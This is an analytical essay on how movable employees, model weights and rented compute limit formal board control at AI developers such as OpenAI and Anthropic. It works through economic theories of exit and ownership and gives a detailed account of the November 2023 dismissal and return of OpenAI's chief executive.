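# How movable staff, model weights and compute weaken control over AI companies

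## Who controls an AI company on paper, and what it runs on

AI developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models. The legal structures of OpenAI and Anthropic determine who may dismiss the chief executive, sell the business or stop the release of a model. This legal right to decide is called formal control. At both companies, part of this control is held by people who are responsible for a public mission and have no duty to maximise investors' returns.

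A board's right to say no may give it little control if everything it governs can leave. An AI developer depends on employees who can resign, trained models that are files on a disk, and computing power that often belongs to another firm. OpenAI's directors faced this problem in November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, after employees threatened to go to Microsoft. Whether other boards are as exposed depends partly on the law and partly on the nature of these resources.

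### What the legal forms allow

In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive and must approve the largest decisions, such as a merger. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty, and shareholders can enforce these by suing or by voting the directors out. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, describes the business judgment rule, under which judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A board that refuses to release a profitable model therefore faces little risk in court. Its directors are more at risk of being replaced by whoever elects them, and most attempts to protect an AI developer's mission change who elects the board.

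A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to the charity's purpose, and usually only a fellow director or the state's attorney general can sue them for neglecting that purpose. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A nonprofit can also be the parent of a for-profit company and choose that company's directors.

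A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Delaware's statute also requires them to weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The form lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but it gives outsiders almost no means of making them do so. Only stockholders with at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue over how directors balance these interests, and the affected people cannot sue at all. Some scholars cited in *Amoral Drift* think the form is nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects the directors of an ordinary company who take the public into account.

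In a trust, a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. Most American states also allow purpose trusts, in which the trustee serves a stated aim and there are no individual beneficiaries. If the property is a share that carries the right to elect directors, the trustees can choose part of a board without a claim on the profits. Beneficiaries can sue a negligent trustee, but a purpose trust has none, so its founder has to name someone else who can. Anthropic's legal advisers say that the company can sue the trustees of its trust, and so can stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. *Amoral Drift* objects that such stockholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably not trustees who allow something unsafe and profitable.

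### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. It needed more capital than donations provided, so in 2019 it adopted a for-profit structure, sold stakes to investors and moved its employees into the new structure with equity. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole group. Investors accepted a profit cap of up to 100 times their investment, and under the old rules anything above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains.

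The company then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for changes, and the version that took effect in October 2025 left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. It also removed the cap on profits. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that, at the closing, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the Group, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent.

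The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, although it was not the largest single shareholder. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the holder of that stock has the sole right to appoint the Group's directors. It can also remove them, though the campaign group Not For Private Gain points out that this right is not exclusive. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to sell material assets or change its mission. On safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation's board can stop a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

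The Foundation has used these powers. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, testified in a 2026 trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be held back and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), which reports the testimony, also found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The committee consists of part-time directors. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the Group's board, according to another campaign, *OpenAI Report Card*. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to use the Group's staff and models free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree about what it reasonably needs. But its directors would still depend on employees of the company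 they oversee for their information.

Anthropic achieved a similar result with a different structure. It is a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent, and it has been publicly listed since November 2026, after pricing its shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Its equivalent of the Foundation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds Class T stock, which exists to elect directors and carries no right to profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, set out a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. The board has since grown, and according to Anthropic, directors chosen by the trust became a majority when Vas Narasimhan was appointed.

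That majority can be thin. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as it stood in October, before the listing. Four of the seven seats belonged to the trust, but one of those was vacant, so the trust's directors were three out of six. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

The trust also shares control of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before it sells shares to the public, describes a single Class F share for the founders. This share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Employees get Class E stock, which carries a vote on only a few matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.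 Business partners mostly hold Class N stock, which has no vote at Anthropic, although OpenAI's Class N stock controls that company.

### Staff, weights and compute

All these powers apply to decisions the company makes. The Foundation can refuse to approve a sale of material assets by OpenAI Group, but a researcher's resignation is not an asset sale and doesn't need its approval. The value of formal control therefore depends on what an AI company needs to operate and how firmly it holds those resources.

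A company cannot own its employees, but it normally owns the code they write, and it can protect unpublished methods as trade secrets, meaning confidential information that a court can forbid others to use. It is harder to separate researchers from what they have learned by training large models. These lessons, many of them about which plausible ideas failed, are a large part of a developer's know-how, meaning the unpublished methods, code and experience it needs to train the next model. When someone leaves, the company loses their labour, but the colleagues who stay keep their own knowledge, so the know-how ends up in two places. Most American employees can resign at any time and, unless a contract prevents it, start work for a rival within days. A company that loses a whole team in a week may need many months to replace it, because few people have experience of the largest training runs.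 *Amoral Drift* counts dependence on scarce talent among the things that set AI start-ups apart from other young companies.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that make a model work. The developer normally owns them and keeps them as files. If someone copies the files, the developer can still use the original, but it is no longer the only holder and has no say over what the copy does. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer in about 27 minutes. Afterwards, nobody can be certain of having recovered every copy. Developers therefore guard the files. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's precautions for its Astra model in 2026 included stronger protection and encryption of the weights.

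A copy of the weights gives its holder only the current model, which will fall behind as rivals train better ones. Training a successor takes know-how and compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run models.

Compute is physical, so a chip cannot be copied, and two users cannot both use all of it at once. The developer often does not own the compute it uses. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in May 2026 that his company had supplied the computing power OpenAI needed and had spent significant capital beyond its $13 billion investment (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The sums have grown a great deal since that partnership began. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more.

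Computing hardware is hard to move quickly, because a large data centre usually takes more than a year to build and installed chips have to be switched off to move them to another site. The right to use the hardware can change hands much faster, because its owner can end one customer's access and give the capacity to another. A developer that loses its compute this way still has its weights and staff, but it may have nowhere to run the weights and little work for the staff.

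Some employees and compute suppliers also own part of the company. *Amoral Drift* uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees or suppliers who are essential to a company and hold a large stake in its future profits. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from profit-seeking shareholders but left them open to pressure from staff and suppliers who want profit just as much. Broadcom, for example, supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it financing to help with the payments, and also bought about $1 billion of its stock on 20 November 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

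The argument is probably right about where the pressure comes from, but its claim about which way that pressure pushes is weaker. Employees with valuable shares may still care about the mission, and some joined because of it. A supplier can apply pressure without votes by declining to extend a contract. At Anthropic, at least, votes are not the main source of the partners' influence, because their stock is mostly non-voting.

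### Three kinds of exit

In an exit, people resign from a company to join a competitor or start one. They take their labour and know-how, but the weights and compute contracts should stay behind. The board or trust keeps all its legal powers but has fewer people to exercise them over. The freedom to resign also has benefits. Engineers who think their employer is reckless can refuse to go on helping, new competitors get experienced founders, and directors who govern badly lose their staff. Rules that made resignation harder would strengthen careless boards as well as careful ones.

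A company can exit a contract without anyone changing jobs. A cloud company may stop supplying compute, or a partner with a licence to a developer's technology may continue using it without the developer. The developer can also leave by moving to another supplier. The damage depends on how long the commitment runs, what each side keeps when it ends, and whether anyone else has spare capacity.

When the company itself leaves a jurisdiction, perhaps with its board in full agreement, a regulator, a court or an attorney general loses control over it. A company has several ties to a place and can cut them separately. It can change the state or country where it is registered, move its headquarters, or train its models in a data centre abroad while its staff stay where they are.

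Officials in both Delaware and California could bargain over OpenAI's restructuring because the company is registered in Delaware and has its headquarters in California. In the memorandum with California's Attorney General, OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in the state, subject to its directors' legal duties and to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission. The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a move, which gives the state time to review the move but no express right to veto it.

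## How a threat to leave weakens formal control

A threat to leave can change a board's decision even if nobody leaves. In an exit threat, people or partners say they will take what the company needs elsewhere unless the board changes a decision. The threat is credible if they could carry it out and would gain by doing so. The board then has to decide whether giving way would be worse than losing them. Economists developed most of this reasoning between 1970 and 2001, using printers, an advertising agency and a yacht as examples.

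### Exit, voice and real authority

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members or customers of a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. The option of exit strengthens voice because managers listen more closely to people who could leave, though departures can weaken it because those who have left no longer argue from inside. The first to leave may also be the people the organisation most needs. *Talent in Distressed Firms*, a study of companies approaching financial distress, found that the most talented workers were 30 per cent more likely to leave than the average worker.

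In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the boss succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, provided their interests are not too far apart, because she might do worse by choosing blindly. If a board understands 20 per cent of the decisions it faces and its managers understand 90 per cent, the board makes its own choice in 20 per cent of cases. It approves the managers' choice in another 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9), although it could overrule them every time. In the remaining 8 per cent, nobody knows enough to act.

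This explains how a board can gradually lose control because it lacks information. A threat to leave also works on fully informed directors, who may reverse a decision even though they still prefer it. Aghion and Tirole left quitting out of their main model because the boss's choices there never make the subordinate worse off than having no project. They noted that quitting becomes relevant if the boss's preferred project would make the subordinate much worse off. A poorly informed board is in a weaker position when staff threaten to leave, since it may depend on its managers to find out how many people would really resign.

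### What an owner can withhold

A contract cannot cover everything that might happen. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) defined ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. If a publisher's contract with a printer does not mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to do one, and the publisher may have to pay more to get it. Ownership therefore gives bargaining power in situations that nobody planned for.

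Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, showed how this power extends to people, whom nobody can own. They treated ownership as the right to exclude others from an asset, such as a machine, a building or a list of clients. In their example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine worth 240 to a tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal three-way split would give him 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he and the chef can replace the skipper and split the 240 equally. The chef would get 120, so he learns the cuisine. The tycoon influences the chef's choice by controlling the yacht, where the chef's skill is useful.

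The example assumes that no other yachts are cruising nearby. An AI researcher is in the chef's position if only one employer has the models and chips that the work requires. If another company has comparable models and chips, the board can still lock the researcher out, but the researcher loses little. A party's outside option is what it can get by leaving, and a good one takes away most of the owner's influence.

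If a company consists only of people, its owner has nothing to lock them out of. *High tech labour markets* (2010) describes a case from Oliver Hart's 1995 book on the theory of the firm, in which one company buys another whose workers are linked only by their own telephones and computers. The workers could announce that they had become a new firm, and the buyer would have paid for nothing. Hart concluded that a firm needs some non-human asset as "glue".

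Rajan and Zingales (2001), in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, argued that people can also hold a company together, and that the company may not control them. For example, institutional investors in the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi tried to curb the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left and took many key executives and some important clients with him. The investors had the legal power to cut his pay, but his colleagues and clients had grown used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him. Rajan and Zingales thought the directors should have decided years earlier who reported to whom and who dealt with which clients, so that fewer people depended on him.

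Rajan and Zingales argued in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) that controlling access to a critical resource can be a better source of power than owning it. This suggests that an AI developer's board should care about who can use the weights and the largest clusters of chips, and about whether one executive manages every important relationship. Few boards examine these details, and part-time directors would find it hard to do so.

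Hart and Holmstrom (2002), in *Theory of Firm Scope*, observed that the theory seems to describe owner-managed firms better than large companies, whose chief executives often own little of what they run. The same is true of the directors of a nonprofit or the trustees of Anthropic's trust. But the idea of ownership as a right to exclude still fits them, because Hart and Moore separated that right from any claim on profits.

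### Why staff, weights and compute are worth more together

Hart and Moore also imagined splitting the yacht into a galley and a hull, each useless without the other. If the chef owned one and the skipper owned the other, either could block the voyage. They concluded that the same person should own assets that depend so heavily on each other.

AI developers rarely manage this, since they often rent their chips and cannot own their staff. Suppose staff, weights or compute would each earn 10 a year alone, any two would earn 30, and all three would earn 100. A team of researchers adds 70 to a company that already has weights and compute, but only 10 to a company with neither. The developer loses 70 when the team leaves, far more than the 10 the team could earn alone. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why departing staff are most dangerous when they join a company that already has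 the other two resources.

Microsoft was such a company in November 2023. A commentary carried by OODA Loop pointed out that it already had a perpetual licence to OpenAI's source code and model weights, with an exception for artificial general intelligence. It might have lacked the talent to exploit them. The commentary suggested that Microsoft could be said to have acquired OpenAI for $0 by hiring its staff.

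### The board's choice

A simple model illustrates when a board should resist. Suppose staff threaten to leave together unless the board reverses a decision. The board values the outcome at *v* if it insists and the staff stay, at *m* if it gives way, and at *d* if it insists and they leave, with *v* > *m* > *d*. Let *p* be the probability that the staff leave if the board insists.

Insisting is worth (1 − *p*)*v* + *pd* on average, and giving way is worth *m*. The board should therefore insist only if

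*p* < (*v* − *m*) / (*v* − *d*).

With *v* = 100, *m* = 40 and *d* = 10, the threshold is 60/90, or about 67 per cent. If the directors think the chance of a mass departure is 50 per cent, insisting is worth 55 and they should insist. If they think it is 80 per cent, insisting is worth only 28 and they should give way, although their legal powers are the same in both cases.

The board can improve its position by making departure less likely. It might give staff shares that they forfeit if they leave, or win them over before it announces the decision. It can also make departure less damaging. For example, obligations might follow the departing assets, so that a model's safety restrictions still apply when another company runs it. If this raises *d* from 10 to 30, the threshold becomes 60/70, or about 86 per cent. At an 80 per cent chance of departure, insisting is then worth 44, compared with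 40 for giving way, so the board should insist. If *d* rose to 40, the threat would have no force, because a mass departure would be no worse than giving way.

Reducing the damage has an advantage when directors cannot estimate *p* well, because it also limits the harm from a wrong estimate. It also leaves employees free to resign, although a new employer may be less keen to hire them if restrictions come with the work.

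A board that expects further disputes should also consider how giving way would affect the next one. Staff who have won once will find it easier to threaten again. If this lowers *m* from 40 to 20, with *d* at its original 10, the threshold rises from 67 to 89 per cent. Yet the value *v* is only the directors' estimate, and they may have misjudged the decision. Hundreds of resignation threats from people who know the technology well are evidence that they have. The threat can be a useful check on a board that answers to nobody else. Fried and Reiter (2026) worry about such boards in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*.

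### The staff's choice

Employees face a coordination problem because each one's best choice depends on what the others do. Someone who resigns alone loses colleagues and perhaps valuable shares, and the board can usually find a replacement. But if most of the team leaves, anyone who stays is at a company that may not survive.

Suppose that an employee values staying at 8 if the others also stay and accept the board's decision. Leaving with most of the others is worth 9, leaving almost alone is worth 4, and staying after most have left is worth 3. Employees would do better by leaving together than by accepting the decision, so their threat to leave can be credible, but nobody wants to go first. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what employees expect the others to do. With these numbers, an employee does better by leaving if she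 thinks the chance of a mass departure is above 40 per cent.

A job offer open to everyone changes this calculation. If it raises the value of leaving almost alone from 4 to 6, she should leave once the chance exceeds 25 per cent. A public letter raises her estimate of that chance, because each signature makes a mass departure look more likely to those who have not signed. Signing is also much less risky than resigning, so people can show their intentions before they take the larger risk. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had both a letter threatening to leave and what *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes as Microsoft's assurance of positions for all of them. However, a signature does not prove that someone would leave, and a board that gives way does not learn how many would have left.

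Shares can hold a workforce together in normal times but make it less stable in a crisis. Rajan and Zingales pointed out that delayed vesting gives employees a reason to stay, because they receive their shares only after a set period at the company. Widely held shares also coordinate expectations, because everyone who owns them gains if the company remains the leader. But they warned that this arrangement makes a firm fragile, since a mistake can give competitors an opening just as the firm's unity is in doubt. Once employees expect their colleagues to leave, their own unvested shares look less valuable, so they give up less by leaving too.

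### Amoral drift

It is still unclear whether staff will press a board to be more careful or less, but an argument about takeovers suggests one answer. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to give up social commitments that most of their shareholders support.

In their numerical example, a company can make $100 without polluting, or $150 while causing $60 of damage. A shareholder will vote for the clean option if she gives a dollar of damage more than five-sixths of the weight she gives a dollar of profit. A bidder who cares only about money then offers $120 for the whole company, divided among its shares. He announces that if he gains a majority, he will force out the remaining shareholders at a lower price.

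If the bid fails, a shareholder who sold has still received more than her shares are worth under the clean policy, and she can buy them back. If it succeeds, she has avoided the lower price. Her few shares are very unlikely to decide the result, so she does not feel responsible for it. She sells, and so does everyone else, although most of them would have voted against the bid. Directors who foresee this may drop the clean policy themselves to avoid a takeover. Nobody has a similar incentive to buy a dirty company and clean it up, because a buyer who paid $150 for it would lose $50 by doing so.

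If the offer holds only when enough shareholders accept, there are two stable outcomes, as with the employees, and the bid succeeds if shareholders expect it to. Hart and Zingales also conceded that American law has weakened the original mechanism. Courts have made it hard to threaten a much lower second price, and common takeover defences effectively force a bidder to win a vote. Hart and Zingales expected some drift to continue because many directors believe, mistakenly in their view, that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value.

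According to *Amoral Drift*, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School was the first to apply the idea to AI companies. His article *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) drew lessons from the dispute at OpenAI a few weeks after it happened. Its central point, as Matteo Gatti explains in a review for the legal journal Jotwell, is that OpenAI's investors had no formal say over the nonprofit's board, but Microsoft could hire Altman and his colleagues directly. Tallarita compared this to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. A company may bind itself with strict rules, but others can hire its talent and use its knowledge without following those rules.

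Hiring a company's staff is closer to buying the company for Microsoft than for most employers. A buyer also gets the company's contracts, customers and property, while an employer gets only the staff who agree to come. Microsoft's licence and data centres supplied much of what hiring alone would not.

Tallarita also expected investors to give less money to a company with a watertight ban on putting profit first than to rivals with vaguer commitments. He recommended placing stronger limits on investors and executives, and appointing directors who see AI's risks differently from its developers. According to Board Agenda, he also thought directors need both independence and positive reasons to pursue a social goal. He thought the best hope for private governance was to make safety profitable, but that governments would have to take over for catastrophic risks.

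*Amoral Drift* applies the idea to superstakeholders instead of ordinary shareholders. It argues that a young AI company pays partly in shares because it needs expensive researchers and computing power, but banks are reluctant to lend to it. An employee on a fixed salary, or a supplier waiting for payment, has reason to prefer a stable company. Once they hold shares, they also gain from risky strategies that might make the company far more valuable. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between two employee share sales about a year apart, which shows how large the gains can be.

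Employees and suppliers can stop the company from working, unlike ordinary shareholders who might want the same risks. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. The superstakeholder argument therefore still applies despite the takeover defences that Hart and Zingales described. A bidder for Anthropic would face the founders' majority of general votes and the trust's right to elect directors, but an engineering team can leave without winning a vote.

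### Profit-minded staff or indispensable staff?

Staff who threaten to leave over a matter of conscience can put as much pressure on a board as staff who want profit, because the model of the board's choice includes only the probability that they leave and the loss to the company if they do. Maurice Saatchi's colleagues and clients were valuable because they worked well with him, whether or not they owned shares. Even a large shareholding gives staff little power to threaten the company if they are easy to replace.

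The direction of the pressure depends more on employees' motives. Employees who want stricter safety rules can also threaten to leave, and some have acted on such concerns. Former OpenAI employees, for example, founded Anthropic with a stated commitment to safety. But leaving is not always a good way to make the old employer more careful. *Exit vs Voice*, a working paper on divestment and boycotts, found that in competitive markets, exit does less than voice to make companies act responsibly. This result may not fully apply to researchers, who are harder to replace than investors or customers. A protest resignation hurts a careless company most when the person who leaves is hard to replace and others follow.

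Drift could occur even among staff who mostly care about the mission. In Hart and Zingales's model, shareholders sell because none of them expects to decide the outcome, and an employee adding the five-hundredth name to a letter may feel equally free of responsibility. According to ProMarket, drift follows if shareholders judge an action only by its consequences, but it may not if they ask, as Immanuel Kant did, whether everyone should act that way. A secret ballot might also give a different result from a public letter, because employees would say what the company should do without first seeing how many colleagues had already decided.

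Shared ownership probably makes pressure for profit easier to organise. Employees may disagree about how dangerous a model is, but everyone with shares loses money if the company collapses. *Amoral Drift* therefore explains persuasively why staff and suppliers might unite against a safety-minded board, but it explains less convincingly where their power comes from. Profit-minded staff would have had little leverage if OpenAI could have replaced them within a week.

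As a remedy, *Amoral Drift* considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. It warns that safety is hard to measure, that a board drifting from its mission could manipulate the measure, and that harm may appear long after a typical three-year award has paid out. It also considers paying staff in cash, which the company would raise through bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals. Few investors may want to buy such bonds. Cash would weaken the staff's interest in risky growth but would not make them easier to replace. Staff would also have no unvested shares to lose by leaving, so their threat to leave might be more credible than before.

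## The OpenAI board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. Most of the detailed evidence about those five days comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival AI company, accused the defendants of betraying the charity he had helped to fund. A jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in April and May 2026 and rejected his claims because he had filed them too late (Swift, 2026), so the verdict did not settle what happened during those five days. The witnesses testified under oath, but most of them had a reputation or a large shareholding to protect.

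### The dismissal

The board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The other four voted to remove Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

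In a deposition for the lawsuit, Sutskever said that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman. It had not seemed feasible until departures left a board whose majority was not obviously friendly with Altman. He then wrote a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

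The outside directors already had their own complaints. Toner and McCauley had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter a year earlier, according to GeekWire, whose account draws on more than 200 court documents. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported.

The four directors signed the dismissal on 16 November and told Murati that night that she would be interim chief executive. They had not asked Altman or Brockman for their side or consulted Microsoft or any other investor, as Field and Lopatto noted in their trial reports for The Verge. They told Altman at noon on Friday. They also published a statement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", without giving an example. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had found out 10 or 15 minutes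 earlier, when Murati called him.

The board also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. By that night, Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers had also resigned. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in an email that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would follow. Staff were apparently threatening to leave before Microsoft had publicly offered them jobs.

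### Microsoft's offer

On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By 8.25 that evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"). The papers were ready to file when the Washington state office opened on Monday, according to GeekWire. Microsoft estimated that it would cost about $25 billion to take in OpenAI's team, match their pay and replace their unvested shares.

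The directors, looking for an alternative of their own, discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have run OpenAI. Field and Lopatto reported that Toner testified she thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever opposed the merger, while the other directors were more open to it. He recalled that on a call that weekend, Anthropic's leaders were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended quickly.

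Altman came back to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, but that night the board replaced Murati, who by then wanted Altman back, with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Nadella announced the same night that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who came with them. By Monday, employees were saying that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI.

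Nadella and Toner later gave different accounts of this offer. Nadella testified that he feared Altman and Brockman would start a new company or join a competitor such as Google. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He also claimed he had wanted to help the board regain control of its employees. Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement had "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together and given Altman much more leverage, as Luciano-Adams reported.

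Both accounts are plausible. Microsoft's standing offer made researchers less likely to scatter to its competitors. It also let employees leave OpenAI without losing their colleagues or, if Microsoft matched their shares, much of their money. This weakened the board's position, whatever Nadella intended.

### The letter

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees accused the board, in an open letter, of undermining the company and failing to provide evidence for its allegations against Altman. The signatories threatened to join the new Microsoft subsidiary "imminently unless all current board members resign" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, although he was on the board himself, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

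News reports gave different totals because people kept signing throughout the day. Early reports counted more than 500 names. The total was 738 by 5.10 p.m. Eastern time, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, and 747 of 770 employees (97 per cent) by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The figure of 747 is the latest exact count, although some later accounts put the total at "more than 750".

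The board didn't give in immediately. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told reporters that the directors were prepared to test whether employees would really quit. Murati had already warned Altman by text that the letter "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Field published these messages in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They came from 78 texts that Murati and Altman exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning.

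Some investors were also exploring legal action, and customers were approaching Anthropic and another developer, Cohere, in case OpenAI collapsed. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries. Murati asked Nadella for a public statement that would bring the team together, because she feared losing researchers to Google DeepMind or Musk.

### The new board

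By Tuesday Altman was negotiating over who would sit on a new board, and he asked Microsoft executives for their opinions. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that they had discussed 14 candidates, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He had objected to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. One of his own suggestions, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, joined the board in March 2024.

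Microsoft had no seat on the board and no right to choose directors. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions, GeekWire reported. The texts partly support him. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers "too risky", but Altman said he would accept Summers, and Summers got the seat. Still, Altman asked whether Microsoft could "live with" the proposed board, and directors who knew that their staff might move to Microsoft had good reason to care about the answer.

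Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat, was joined by Summers and the technology executive Bret Taylor. Altman agreed to an internal investigation and did not regain his board seat until 2024. Meyer (2023) called the outcome "pretty ideal for Microsoft" in the title of an article the next morning.

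Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his suggested directors had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed to be mature enough to make sure OpenAI didn't "blow up". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she had worried about the new directors' lack of safety experience. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, and it dissolved Campbell's team later that year. The change of directors may have contributed to these decisions, but the testimony does not establish that it did.

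Taylor and Altman both pointed out that the old board formally took every one of these decisions, including appointing its successors. Altman had been more candid on a 2024 podcast, where he said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure. Musk's lawyer played the clip in court, according to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

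### Could Microsoft have carried on alone?

Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". He explained at the trial that "below" meant computing power, "around" meant the interface through which customers reach OpenAI's models, and "above" meant Microsoft products such as Copilot, its AI assistant. He also claimed that Microsoft had the rights to continue the work without OpenAI. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers cited in court his boast that "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data".

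The claim about compute was largely true. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has since written that the company relied on a single supplier at the time, and that supplier was Microsoft. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had put scarce resources into OpenAI's instead of giving them to its own AI teams. Microsoft would have kept the machines if OpenAI had collapsed, but if OpenAI had survived with fewer staff, Microsoft would presumably have had to keep serving it or break its commitments.

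Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's code and model weights, which gave it much of the legal freedom Nadella described. The claim about data is harder for outsiders to check.

Nadella's claim about people was the weakest. He testified that Microsoft had left much of its core development work to OpenAI and taken on "a massive dependency", according to GeekWire. In a 2022 email, he had insisted that a new agreement give Microsoft OpenAI's know-how as well as its products. Microsoft later won the right to place 20 engineers inside OpenAI, a small number compared with OpenAI's staff of 770. Microsoft had many capable engineers, but few could have had the same experience of training OpenAI's largest models.

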